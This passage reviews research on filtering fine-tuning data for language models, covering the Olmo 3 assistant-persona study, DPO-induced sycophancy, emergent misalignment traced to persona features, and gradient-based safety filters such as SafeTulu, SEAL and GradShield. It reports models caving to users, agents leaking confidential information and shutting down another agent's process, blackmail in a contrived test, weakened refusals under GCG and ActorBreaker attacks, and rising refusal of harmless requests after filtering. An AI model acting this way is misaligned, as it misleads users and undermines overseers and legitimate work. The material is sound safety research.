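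The result for feelings is especially odd. Only about 0.2% of the examples use the word "valid" together with words such as "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2% contain the word "feeling". Removing the top 10% was several times more than enough to cover all of these examples, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. For presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of the data in the order the judge had ranked it, and the behaviour declined no faster than with random removal.

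The researchers then trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although the tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker. A model can therefore pick up a liberal lean or a habit of presenting both sides from data with little or no discussion of politics or ethics.

Refusal didn't increase at all after this narrow training. When Rosser and Lee added to the coding problems the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model began refusing again. Removing such examples weakened refusal and adding them restored it, which is good evidence that a filter can find the examples that cause it. The probe was about as useful as the judge for this and cost much less to run.

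Deleting bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold, although this should have been the easiest behaviour to remove because a simple search finds every instance. This finding is less secure than the others. A commenter on the post reported a quick replication, done with Claude, in which deleting the markers did help when applied to the right data, and said that the original test had covered only the coding examples. Using a chat template, the commenter also found bold text in 69% of the model's answers before fine-tuning, whereas Rosser and Lee had found it in 29%. If the higher figure is right, fine-tuning had much less room to increase the use of bold. The commenter acknowledged that the two sets of questions may have differed.

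### Two explanations

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Each example in the data may move the model a little towards the behaviour. Or, before fine-tuning, the model may have learned an assistant persona, a character with a whole set of habits, and any fine-tuning that makes the model act as an assistant brings out the whole set.

Suppose fine-tuning raises a behaviour from 20% to 80% of answers. If 25,000 examples contribute equally, removing any 10% of them lowers the rate to 74%, and removing any 25% lowers it to 65%. If any 1,000 examples are enough to trigger the persona, a filter can remove 24,000 without changing the rate. Ranking the examples better doesn't help in either case. A test with 100 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points at these rates, so it would often miss a fall from 80% to 74%. For most of the behaviours, the experiment can rule out a small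 set of examples as the source, but it can't easily distinguish between these two explanations.

Rosser and Lee lean towards the persona. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 goes through mid-training on about 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. This material includes Tulu 3, which the developers also drew on for the fine-tuning data. The model may therefore have met the assistant's habits already. Rosser and Lee looked for them in several ways:

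- They began the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", a common opening in its own reasoning. This moved all the behaviours except refusal towards their levels after fine-tuning, and for some it closed the whole gap.
- They counted only the answers in which the model behaved like a usable assistant, which had a similar effect.
- They took answers from the published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. It usually produced the behaviour too, but not for refusal or validating feelings.

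The second comparison rests on little data, because the mid-trained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time. Their own fine-tuned model gave one 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version.

Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model both to refuse and to validate feelings, but filtering removed only refusal. The persona explanation doesn't account for why the model still validated feelings. It may have learned that behaviour from many examples that each contributed a little.

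Some commenters objected that mid-training and fine-tuning use such similar data that the boundary between them means little. Rosser and Lee had tried to address this by starting from the model before mid-training. After four times as much fine-tuning, that model also became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better than before on the two behaviours they retested, especially for validating feelings at 10%. Training on narrow data also reproduced less of the full set of behaviours. One would expect both changes if mid-training had supplied part of the persona.

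The study was also limited by its use of LoRA and a small sample, and a model might learn more from individual examples in a full fine-tuning run. The resulting model only partly behaved like an assistant. Another commenter thought the title was too broad, and one of the researchers agreed that the results provide no evidence about filtering pretraining data.

### A preference spread over a whole dataset

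The best evidence that a lesson can be spread thinly across many examples comes from DPO, the next stage of Olmo 3's training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions that they could answer correctly, then had the user object. DPO raised the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter model gave up its correct answer from 12% to 32%.

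The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn of conversation. The user corrects a fact in 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, typically by asking for an update the model had missed.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The larger model is 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user who objects. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

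They repeated the training with 15 pairs of models. The log ratio ln(s_C/s_R) explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates, where s_C is the rate for the model that wrote the chosen answers and s_R is the rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones. A log ratio is a natural choice because DPO trains on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much of the effect comes from the contrast between the answers.

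Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's method, which had worked well on harmful compliance in Olmo 2, to remove up to 60,000 pairs, almost a quarter of the data. This had only a weak effect on sycophancy. They also selected pairs that should make the model as sycophantic as possible, but these had little more effect than a random selection. If a small group of pairs caused the sycophancy, at least one of these attempts should have found them. A persona could still be involved, because rewarding the larger model's answers may strengthen a character that tends to agree with users.

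A model may also learn a behaviour from a few tokens in each of very many examples. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) found that scoring whole examples was nearly useless for filtering out two of three animal preferences in Olmo 3, while scoring single tokens worked better.

### Phantom transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for traits that pass from one model to another through training data and survive attempts to clean the data, even when the defender knows how they got there. This can also happen when no one intends to pass on a particular trait. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent using software tools. In some steps the agent did something harmful to finish its task, such as shutting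 down another agent's process. Dixit then had a language model delete those steps and trained a second model on what was left. A third set of records was harmless from the start.

The table shows how often each model leaked confidential information in a test scenario unrelated to the training tasks.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
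| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps included | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Records that were harmless from the start did much less damage, so something other than the harmful steps must explain the gap between 15.5% and 24.6%. Dixit concludes that the intent behind the data had spread through the whole record. A language model flagged nothing suspicious in the tool names.

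A simpler cause may be that the cleaning procedure left each record's opening instructions unchanged, including the list of tools available to the agent. In the harmful records, this list was meant to include tools for monitoring resources and permissions, which the harmless set did not need. The cleaned records could therefore still have described an agent equipped to compete for resources. Dixit did not test this, but suggests renaming the tools at random to find out whether the wording matters.

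The leaking rates also come from one model and one version of the test prompt. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in another set of tests, so the effect is narrow. It is still a problem for a filter that judges agent data one action at a time, because such a filter would have approved the cleaned records.

One of the *Phantom Transfer* researchers commented on the Olmo study that the two explanations may work together. In this account, features scattered through the text evoke a persona in ways people can't interpret, and the persona produces the behaviour. One of the Olmo researchers replied that the features might be subtle but readable. For instance, if a model has become fond of Catholicism, an expert on Catholicism might notice that every training example slightly favours it. The disagreement matters for filtering because a better reader could catch subtle but readable features,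 but not ones that people can't interpret.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that people can also deliberately make data that pass safety screens and still misalign a model.

### Replacing answers instead of dropping prompts

Even when a behaviour has a recognisable source, deleting that source may not remove it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) examines two behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash: blackmail in a contrived test, and date confusion, in which the model expresses doubt that the year is really 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts. The trained model showed both behaviours when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely did not when the researchers used the original Olmo answers, which came from other models.

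They then mixed the two sets of answers. In 734 of the prompts, at least one answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause date confusion, and doing the opposite removed it. But when they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers everywhere else, the confusion stayed almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

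Google DeepMind suggests that the model still learns the behaviour from milder or related versions of it in the remaining answers. That would also help explain why rewriting answers worked better than deleting them for Luo and colleagues.

In random mixtures, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to the share of Gemini answers, as it would if each answer contributed a little. Blackmail increased with fewer Gemini answers, and those to just 89 safety-related prompts were enough. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them. These differences are evidence against a single "Gemini persona" that training switches on or off. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely cause, because the model that wrote the answers and the model that learned from them started from different parameters.

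### Tracing personas to pretraining

The persona explanation implies that the character existed before fine-tuning, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some support for this. It identifies a direction in the activations of chat models that corresponds to acting as an assistant. Adding that direction to the same models before any chat training made them describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports something similar for bad behaviour. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one subject, but learning to be misaligned in general achieves a lower loss and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

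Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the kind of text that such personas come from. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Fine-tune four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Fine-tune other copies on good answers in the same subjects.
2. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features that are more active in the misaligned copies, and pick about 30 candidates per model whose descriptions suggest a connection to misalignment.
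3. Steer the well-behaved copies with each feature to see whether it causes misalignment.
4. Rank a million web documents by how strongly they activate the features that do.

Steering with about a fifth of the candidate features caused misaligned answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, normally activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Steering against some features, or towards others that harmful fine-tuning had suppressed, made misaligned models behave almost normally.

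The documents that most strongly activated these features included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political posts. Some features responded to a tone, such as mockery, across many unrelated subjects.

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning on this material would cause misalignment. They cleaned up 1,000 of the documents and paired each with a suitable question. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and 32% of its answers were incoherent. When it was trained instead on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents, the misaligned share rose to 10.4% and the incoherent share fell to 9.6%. With synthetic answers based on random documents, the misaligned share was 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributed to misalignment, but only when it was written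 as fluent replies from an assistant.

One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. In that case, a few well-formed answers can indicate the character without describing it, and a filter that searches fine-tuning data for villainous text would miss them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models trained on stories gave the assistant the habits of the characters who most resembled it.

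If traits are linked, a filter also has to consider behaviours that accompany the one it targets. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models that had learned an association between two behaviours. Instructing these models to show one behaviour also brought out the other, which never appeared in models without the earlier training. The researchers suggest that such prompts could reveal these links without further fine-tuning.

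The tracing by Vetter and colleagues is correlational. The four models' pretraining data are not public, so the million documents came from Olmo 3's data, and the models may not have been trained on them. Strong activation on a villain's biography also doesn't show that such biographies created the feature. Testing that would require pretraining a model without them and checking whether harmful fine-tuning still produced the same persona, which was beyond the researchers' computing budget.

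## Refusing harmful lessons without losing capability

A filter may find the examples that teach a model a harmful behaviour, but the model can also learn something useful from them. How much capability it loses without them depends on how far the harmful and useful lessons overlap, and on whether the admission rule is applied to each example alone or to the whole set together.

### Two directions in a small model

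Suppose a model has two parameters. Capability grows along the direction (1, 0) and misalignment along (0.6, 0.8), so the dot product of an update with each direction gives its effect on each. Three examples produce these updates:

| Example | Update | Change in capability | Change in misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | (0, −0.75) | 0 | −0.6 |

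Among updates of length 1, A gains the most capability, and B gains the most that is possible without increasing misalignment. B gains √(1 − c²) times as much capability as A, where c is the cosine of the angle between the capability and misalignment directions. Here c is 0.6, so B gains a fifth less than A. If c were 0.95, it would gain 69% less.

Example C adds no capability, but it cancels the misalignment that A adds. Training on both moves the parameters by (1, −0.75), which raises capability by 1 and leaves misalignment unchanged. A rule that excludes every example with a positive effect on misalignment keeps only B and C, for a total capability gain of 0.8. Limiting only the total effect on misalignment keeps all three examples and gains 1.8, also with no misalignment.

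The second rule works only if the effects are additive and the cancellation holds in every situation. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations, it seemed aligned on plain questions, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the code.

A filter is also limited to the updates its examples would produce. If every example would produce update A, no filtering rule can produce update B, although rewriting the examples might.

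### Where to draw the line

Let cᵢ and mᵢ be the forecast effects of example i on capability and misalignment. Developers can turn these forecasts into decisions in several ways:

| Rule | What it admits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction | All but a set share of examples with the highest mᵢ | Drops the same share from a clean dataset as from a harmful one |
| Adaptive threshold | Examples below a cutoff chosen from the scores or from safety tests | May need another training run for each adjustment |
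| Two-sided comparison | Examples whose gradients align more with safe answers than with harmful ones | Depends on a small set of reference answers |
| Constrained optimisation | The data weights that maximise Σ wᵢcᵢ while keeping Σ wᵢmᵢ below a limit | Needs forecasts of both effects |

The last rule has a simple solution if the effects add up, no example lowers capability and every weight lies between 0 and 1. The filter first admits every example that does not raise misalignment. It then admits the others from highest to lowest cᵢ/mᵢ, the capability gained per unit of added misalignment, until it reaches the limit. With a limit of zero in the example above, it first admits B and C, then A, because C lowers misalignment by as much as A raises it.

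The other rules rank examples by harm alone, so they treat a slightly harmful example that teaches a lot the same as an equally harmful one that teaches nothing. Removing a fixed fraction of examples can work well when a developer knows how much of the data is bad, as Rosser and Lee did in their control experiment with financial advice, but developers rarely know this.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

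The two-sided comparison comes from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), which examines why fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model comply with harmful requests. The starting model, Llama 2 7B Chat, gave no fully harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 0%.

They searched two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, after removing examples with openly harmful content. For reference, they took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They averaged the gradients of the harmful answers and of the refusals, then scored each candidate z by

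score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

They scaled the gradients to equal length, because short examples otherwise dominated the ranking. They also used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether a model is refusing.

Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest gradient-based scores raised attack success to 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples. Selecting examples whose activations were most similar to those of harmful answers raised it to 71.0%. Both figures exceeded the 65.8% from training on 100 openly harmful examples. On Dolly, attack success was 53.3% with gradient-based selection, 31.8% with activation-based selection and 8.2% with random examples.

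The safe answers were essential to the gradient method. When He and colleagues compared Alpaca examples with the harmful answers alone, the lowest-scoring examples did as much damage as the highest-scoring ones, with attack success rates of 53.1% for the lowest and 46.6% for the highest. When they used both sets of answers, the rates were 3.8% for the lowest and 66.5% for the highest. Subtracting the comparison with the safe answers probably helps by cancelling what a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request have in common.

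Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen mathematics examples gave an attack success rate of 56.3%. Rewriting 100 random answers as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the format itself can weaken refusals. A filter that rejects such examples could also remove training in mathematics.

He and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Training on 100 random problems raised accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0%, but also raised attack success from 0% to 41.0%. Training on the 100 problems with the lowest harm scores gave 19.2% accuracy and 19.4% attack success. He and colleagues describe the accuracies as similar, but the safer selection improved accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the random problems. Accuracy varied by about 1.5 points between runs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether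 the safer selection lost most of the improvement or none of it.

### SafeTulu: dropping a fifth of a large dataset

Reddy and colleagues call the version of Tulu 3 left by their gradient filter SafeTulu. Their score, SimpleLoRIF, compares a candidate z with an unsafe answer t by

s(z, t) = Σ (u(z) · u(t)) (v(z) · v(t)), summed over the layers

Here u and v are the two short vectors that represent each layer's compressed gradient. The formula gives the dot product of the compressed gradients without rebuilding them.

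They computed gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, which cut the time by 92% because the backward pass could stop early. They chose four blocks by measuring how well the gradients predicted which mathematics questions a model would newly solve after training. The AUROC was 0.684 with four blocks and 0.65 with two, and more than four added little. They then grouped the unsafe answers into clusters, scored each candidate against its closest cluster, and dropped the highest-scoring 20%, or about 188,000 examples.

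The score separated insecure from secure code in models that fine-tuning on the insecure code had already misaligned, with an AUROC of 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. Before that fine-tuning, the AUROC was only 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The score was therefore little better than guessing as a forecast, even though the researchers supplied it with the answers that the misaligned models would later give.

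The same kind of score was more useful for predicting which examples in Tulu 3 would weaken refusals. The researchers tested the trained models with two attacks, GCG and ActorBreaker. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. ActorBreaker works toward the request through several turns of innocent-looking questions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, GCG first and ActorBreaker second, averaged over three training runs.

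| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
| 20% dropped at random | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| 20% dropped by a language-model judge | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| 20% dropped by He and colleagues' method | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
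| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every column. The ranking used gradients only from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it also helped models from other families and one 13 times the Qwen model's size.

The judge, Qwen 3 8B, read each example and rated its safety from 0 to 5. Dropping a fixed 20% of the data put it at a disadvantage. On the smaller Llama model, the judge did best when it dropped 10%, with a GCG success rate of 35.0%. When it dropped 40%, the rate rose to 39.0%, slightly above the rate for unfiltered data, so a developer who chose the wrong fraction could lose the whole benefit. The gradient filter reached 33.7% when it dropped 10% and 30.3% when it dropped 20%.

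Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge starts to remove data that support safety once it runs out of harmful examples. The gradient filter may do the same. At 20%, it had already removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets that are mostly about harmful requests, and at least one of the removed examples was a plain refusal.

The next table gives the capability scores in percent. Each cell lists the score for random removal first and the score for SafeTulu second.

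| Test | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 21.3 / 22.4 | 15.4 / 15.8 | 14.3 / 13.6 | 31.1 / 31.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 45.2 / 46.1 | 44.2 / 43.4 | 39.5 / 38.0 | 65.7 / 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.8 / 58.1 | 31.9 / 32.6 | 36.4 / 36.7 | 68.3 / 67.5 |
| MATH 500 (harder mathematics) | 31.2 / 32.7 | 15.2 / 14.7 | 7.7 / 9.1 | 41.0 / 41.7 |
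| MBPP (short Python programs) | 40.4 / 40.2 | 23.7 / 25.6 | 8.5 / 12.7 | 55.4 / 55.2 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 28.1 / 27.1 | 21.4 / 19.8 | 22.4 / 23.0 | 45.6 / 45.9 |
| ORBench (refusing harmless requests, lower is better) | 69.7 / 65.1 | 61.6 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 51.1 | 63.8 / 66.5 |

SafeTulu scored higher than random removal in 15 of the 24 comparisons on the first six tests, though most differences were small. Qwen did better on all six tests with either SafeTulu or random removal than with the full dataset, so its improvement with SafeTulu doesn't show that the filter selected the right examples to remove. The runs on the full dataset also varied a lot, with a standard error of 8.2 points on GSM8K.

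Three of the four models refused more harmless requests after training on SafeTulu than after training on data with examples removed at random, and the difference for the smaller Llama model was well outside the sampling error. The added resistance to attack may therefore come partly from a greater tendency to refuse in general.

Both attacks test whether a model complies when someone tries to extract harmful material, not whether it deceives its users, pursues goals of its own or volunteers malicious advice, as models with emergent misalignment do. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specific behaviours such as sycophancy. SafeTulu is good evidence for filtering data that weaken refusals, but we don't know whether the method would also reduce other kinds of misalignment.

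### SEAL: learning which examples conflict with safe data

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for each example instead of scoring it with a fixed formula. They look for the weights that give the lowest loss on a set of safe answers after the model has trained on the weighted data:

minimise L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

To avoid differentiating through a training run, SEAL trains two models. One learns from the safe data and the weighted candidates, and the other from the candidates alone. If the first model predicts a candidate worse than the second does, learning the safe data probably conflicts with learning that candidate, so SEAL lowers its weight. After training, SEAL ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a fixed fraction from the top.

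Shen and colleagues left out the second model in their experiments to save memory. The simplified update lowers an example's weight more when its loss is higher. This may reduce the influence of harmful answers, to which a safety-trained model assigns low probability, but it could also reduce the influence of examples that teach an unfamiliar skill.

In a test of SEAL, researchers mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations and kept 80% of the data. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. For Llama 3 8B, the model trained on SEAL's selection won 69.3% of comparisons on harmful requests and 53.9% on ordinary instructions, while the model trained on a random selection won 56.3% and 50.8%. For Merlinite 7B, the win rates were 61.5% and 55.8% with SEAL, and 50.0% and 55.0%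 with random selection.

The setup made it easier for SEAL to keep useful data. The unsafe conversations made up almost exactly the 20% that SEAL dropped. Its "safe" data were additional instructions from the same source as the useful examples, so the filter had a large sample of what it was supposed to keep. The capability test also came from that source.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the fine-tuning data were harmless. When the filter kept 90% of such a dataset, Llama 2 7B won 52.6% of comparisons on harmful requests and 49.8% on ordinary instructions. With random selection, it won 53.5% and 48.8%. Shen and colleagues attribute the slight loss on ordinary instructions to the smaller dataset.

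Random selection is an important control because training on less data can by itself avoid much of the harm. When Shen and colleagues used smaller models to choose only 20% of the mixed data for Merlinite, its average win rate on safety rose by 14.2 to 14.5 points. A random 20% raised it by 15.2 points. Their method, SEAL, did keep slightly more of the target skill, with gains of 3.3 to 4.7 points compared with 2.9 for random selection.

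### GradShield: finding the cutoff by testing

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models cannot know in advance what share of a customer's data is harmful. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the cutoff until the trained model passes tests of both safety and skill.

The behaviour measure, S, compares two possible first tokens of the model's answer to a harmful request. It is the model's raw score for "I", as in "I cannot help", minus its raw score for "Sure". An example's harm score is the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of S, which is positive when training on the example would make "Sure" more likely. Harm scores computed from one harmful request had a correlation of 0.92 with averages over nine others, so one request was enough.

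The filter works as follows:

1. Train on the whole dataset and test the model's safety. If it passes, keep it and stop.
2. Otherwise, score every example using the original model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two. If two curves fit much better, place the cutoff between the two groups. If not, place it two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Retrain the original model on the examples below the cutoff and test it again.
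5. Lower the cutoff if the new model is unsafe, or raise it if the model has lost too much skill. Repeat up to a set number of times, then reject the dataset.

This procedure removes nothing from a clean dataset, whereas removing a fixed fraction would discard some examples. But its first step trains a model on the harmful data before filtering them, so GradShield protects the model the company releases but not the one trained in that first step.

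The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of 1,000 useful examples and 100 openly harmful ones. The table gives the skill score before fine-tuning, after training on the full mix and after training on the filtered mix. The score is accuracy for every task except summaries, where it measures word overlap with a reference summary. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model did not explicitly refuse.

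| Task | Skill before | Skill, all data | Skill, filtered | Attack success, all data | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 34 | 53 | 53 | 98% | 1% |
| Classifying news | 75 | 92 | 91 | 99% | 5% |
| GSM8K | 86 | 83 | 87 | 97% | 0% |
| Easy science questions | 87 | 97 | 94 | 96% | 4% |
| Hard science questions | 74 | 81 | 79 | 99% | 5% |

On the summarising task, Llama Guard, a classifier that reads the text, reduced attack success to 7%, so gradients added little where the harm was obvious. They helped more when the 100 harmful examples contained nothing openly harmful but trained the model to adopt an obedient identity. In that case, attack success was 75% without filtering, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield, while the skill score stayed at 51. SEAL left attack success at 98% on the openly harmful mixture. One likely reason is that the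 harmful share was much smaller than in SEAL's own experiments.

When harmful examples made up half of the data, attack success was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after a second. When they made up 90% of the data, attack success was still 25% after two rounds. Hu and colleagues also found that the scores stop separating harmful from useful data if the model used to compute them has already trained on harmful examples.

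### Keeping examples with medium-sized gradients

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set out to minimise the loss on a series of new tasks without letting the model's alignment fall by more than a tolerance δ. They measure alignment by changing the parameters in 100 random directions and recording how often the altered models still refuse harmful requests. This measurement is too slow to repeat throughout training, and it has no gradient that could guide the choice of examples.

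They therefore replace the constraint with a rule that needs no harmful or safe reference answers. In each batch, they discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean, compute the gradient size for each remaining example, and train on the 20% closest to the median. They hypothesize that gradients are large where the training answer differs most from what the aligned model would output, and that training on such examples undoes earlier safety training.

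They fine-tuned each of three models in sequence on Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table lists attack success, then average task performance, both as percentages averaged over the training stages.

| Examples used | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 46.5 | 16.6 / 54.2 |
| Random | 31.1 / 58.9 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 11.8 / 55.0 |
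| Medium gradients | 10.2 / 60.9 | 18.3 / 46.4 | 6.0 / 58.1 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 / 60.1 | 13.3 / 44.5 | 3.0 / 56.3 |

Training on examples with medium gradients reduced attack success on all three models without an obvious loss of task performance. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Shrinking large gradients without dropping any examples reduced attack success on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%, so the choice of examples mattered more than the size of the steps. Selecting the examples added 51% to the computation.

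Bach and colleagues also found that the examples in Dolly with large gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with medium gradients. Many of these short-answer examples asked the model to classify something or answer a question from a given text. Their gradients were large because the model tends to write long answers. The filter was therefore rejecting examples because their answers were short, including many examples of ordinary, useful tasks.

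### What the capability tests could have detected

A capability test can reveal a blocked lesson only if training on all the data would have taught it. One way to express the result is the share of the gain that survives filtering:

share kept = (score after filtering − score before training) / (score with all data − score before training)

For GradShield, the share is 100% for summaries, 94% for news, and about 70% for each set of science questions. The science figures suggest a real loss, but each test had only 100 questions, so the loss on the easy set is three answers. On GSM8K, training on all the data lowered accuracy, so there was no gain for the filter to block. Reddy and colleagues don't report the models' scores before fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much each model learned from Tulu 3 or how much of that it kept.

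Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on volunteer-written conversations. They chose it over the newer Qwen2.5, which already followed instructions well before fine-tuning, so that there would be a clear gain to preserve. Training on only the 5% of conversations with the lowest projections onto the "evil" vector kept the whole gain in the conversation score and avoided most of the rise in the evil score. Overall, this faster projection method gave a better trade-off than either influence functions or Concept Influence.

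If 5% of the conversations are enough for the full score, the score cannot show what a model would learn from the other 95%. Those conversations may contain facts, writing styles or specialised advice that a test of multi-turn conversation does not cover.

These studies mostly test common skills, such as school mathematics, short programs, summaries and multiple-choice questions. Large instruction datasets contain thousands of examples of each, so a filter can drop many without a visible loss. A skill taught by a few hundred examples could disappear without changing any of the scores. MedQA was especially uninformative for the three smaller models in the SafeTulu experiments because they scored between 20% and 28%, about what guessing would achieve with four or five options.

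SafeTulu may have blocked one such skill. In a subset of mathematics problems solved with Python, examples containing an error message were 1.71 times as common in the removed data as in the data kept. Typically, the model's code fails, and the model identifies the error and continues. These examples might weaken refusals, as Reddy and colleagues suggest, but they also teach a model to recover when a tool fails. None of the benchmarks tests that ability directly. Reddy and colleagues propose removing only these examples and measuring attack success after retraining. Testing the same model on failed tool calls would also show whether the removal makes it worse at recovering from them.

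The studies also make the choice easier by taking harmful and useful examples from different sources. In the main GradShield and SEAL experiments, a perfect filter could remove every planted harmful example without losing any of the intended skill. The insecure-code experiments are harder because each example teaches both the task and the misalignment, but that task, writing insecure code, is itself undesirable.

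A stronger test would use examples that teach the model a useful skill it lacks, such as programming in an invented language, but also weaken its refusals. The training data would mix these, in known proportions, with examples that teach the same skill without the harm. Researchers could then compare each filter's selection with the best possible one and see whether the filter blocked the skill along with the harm.
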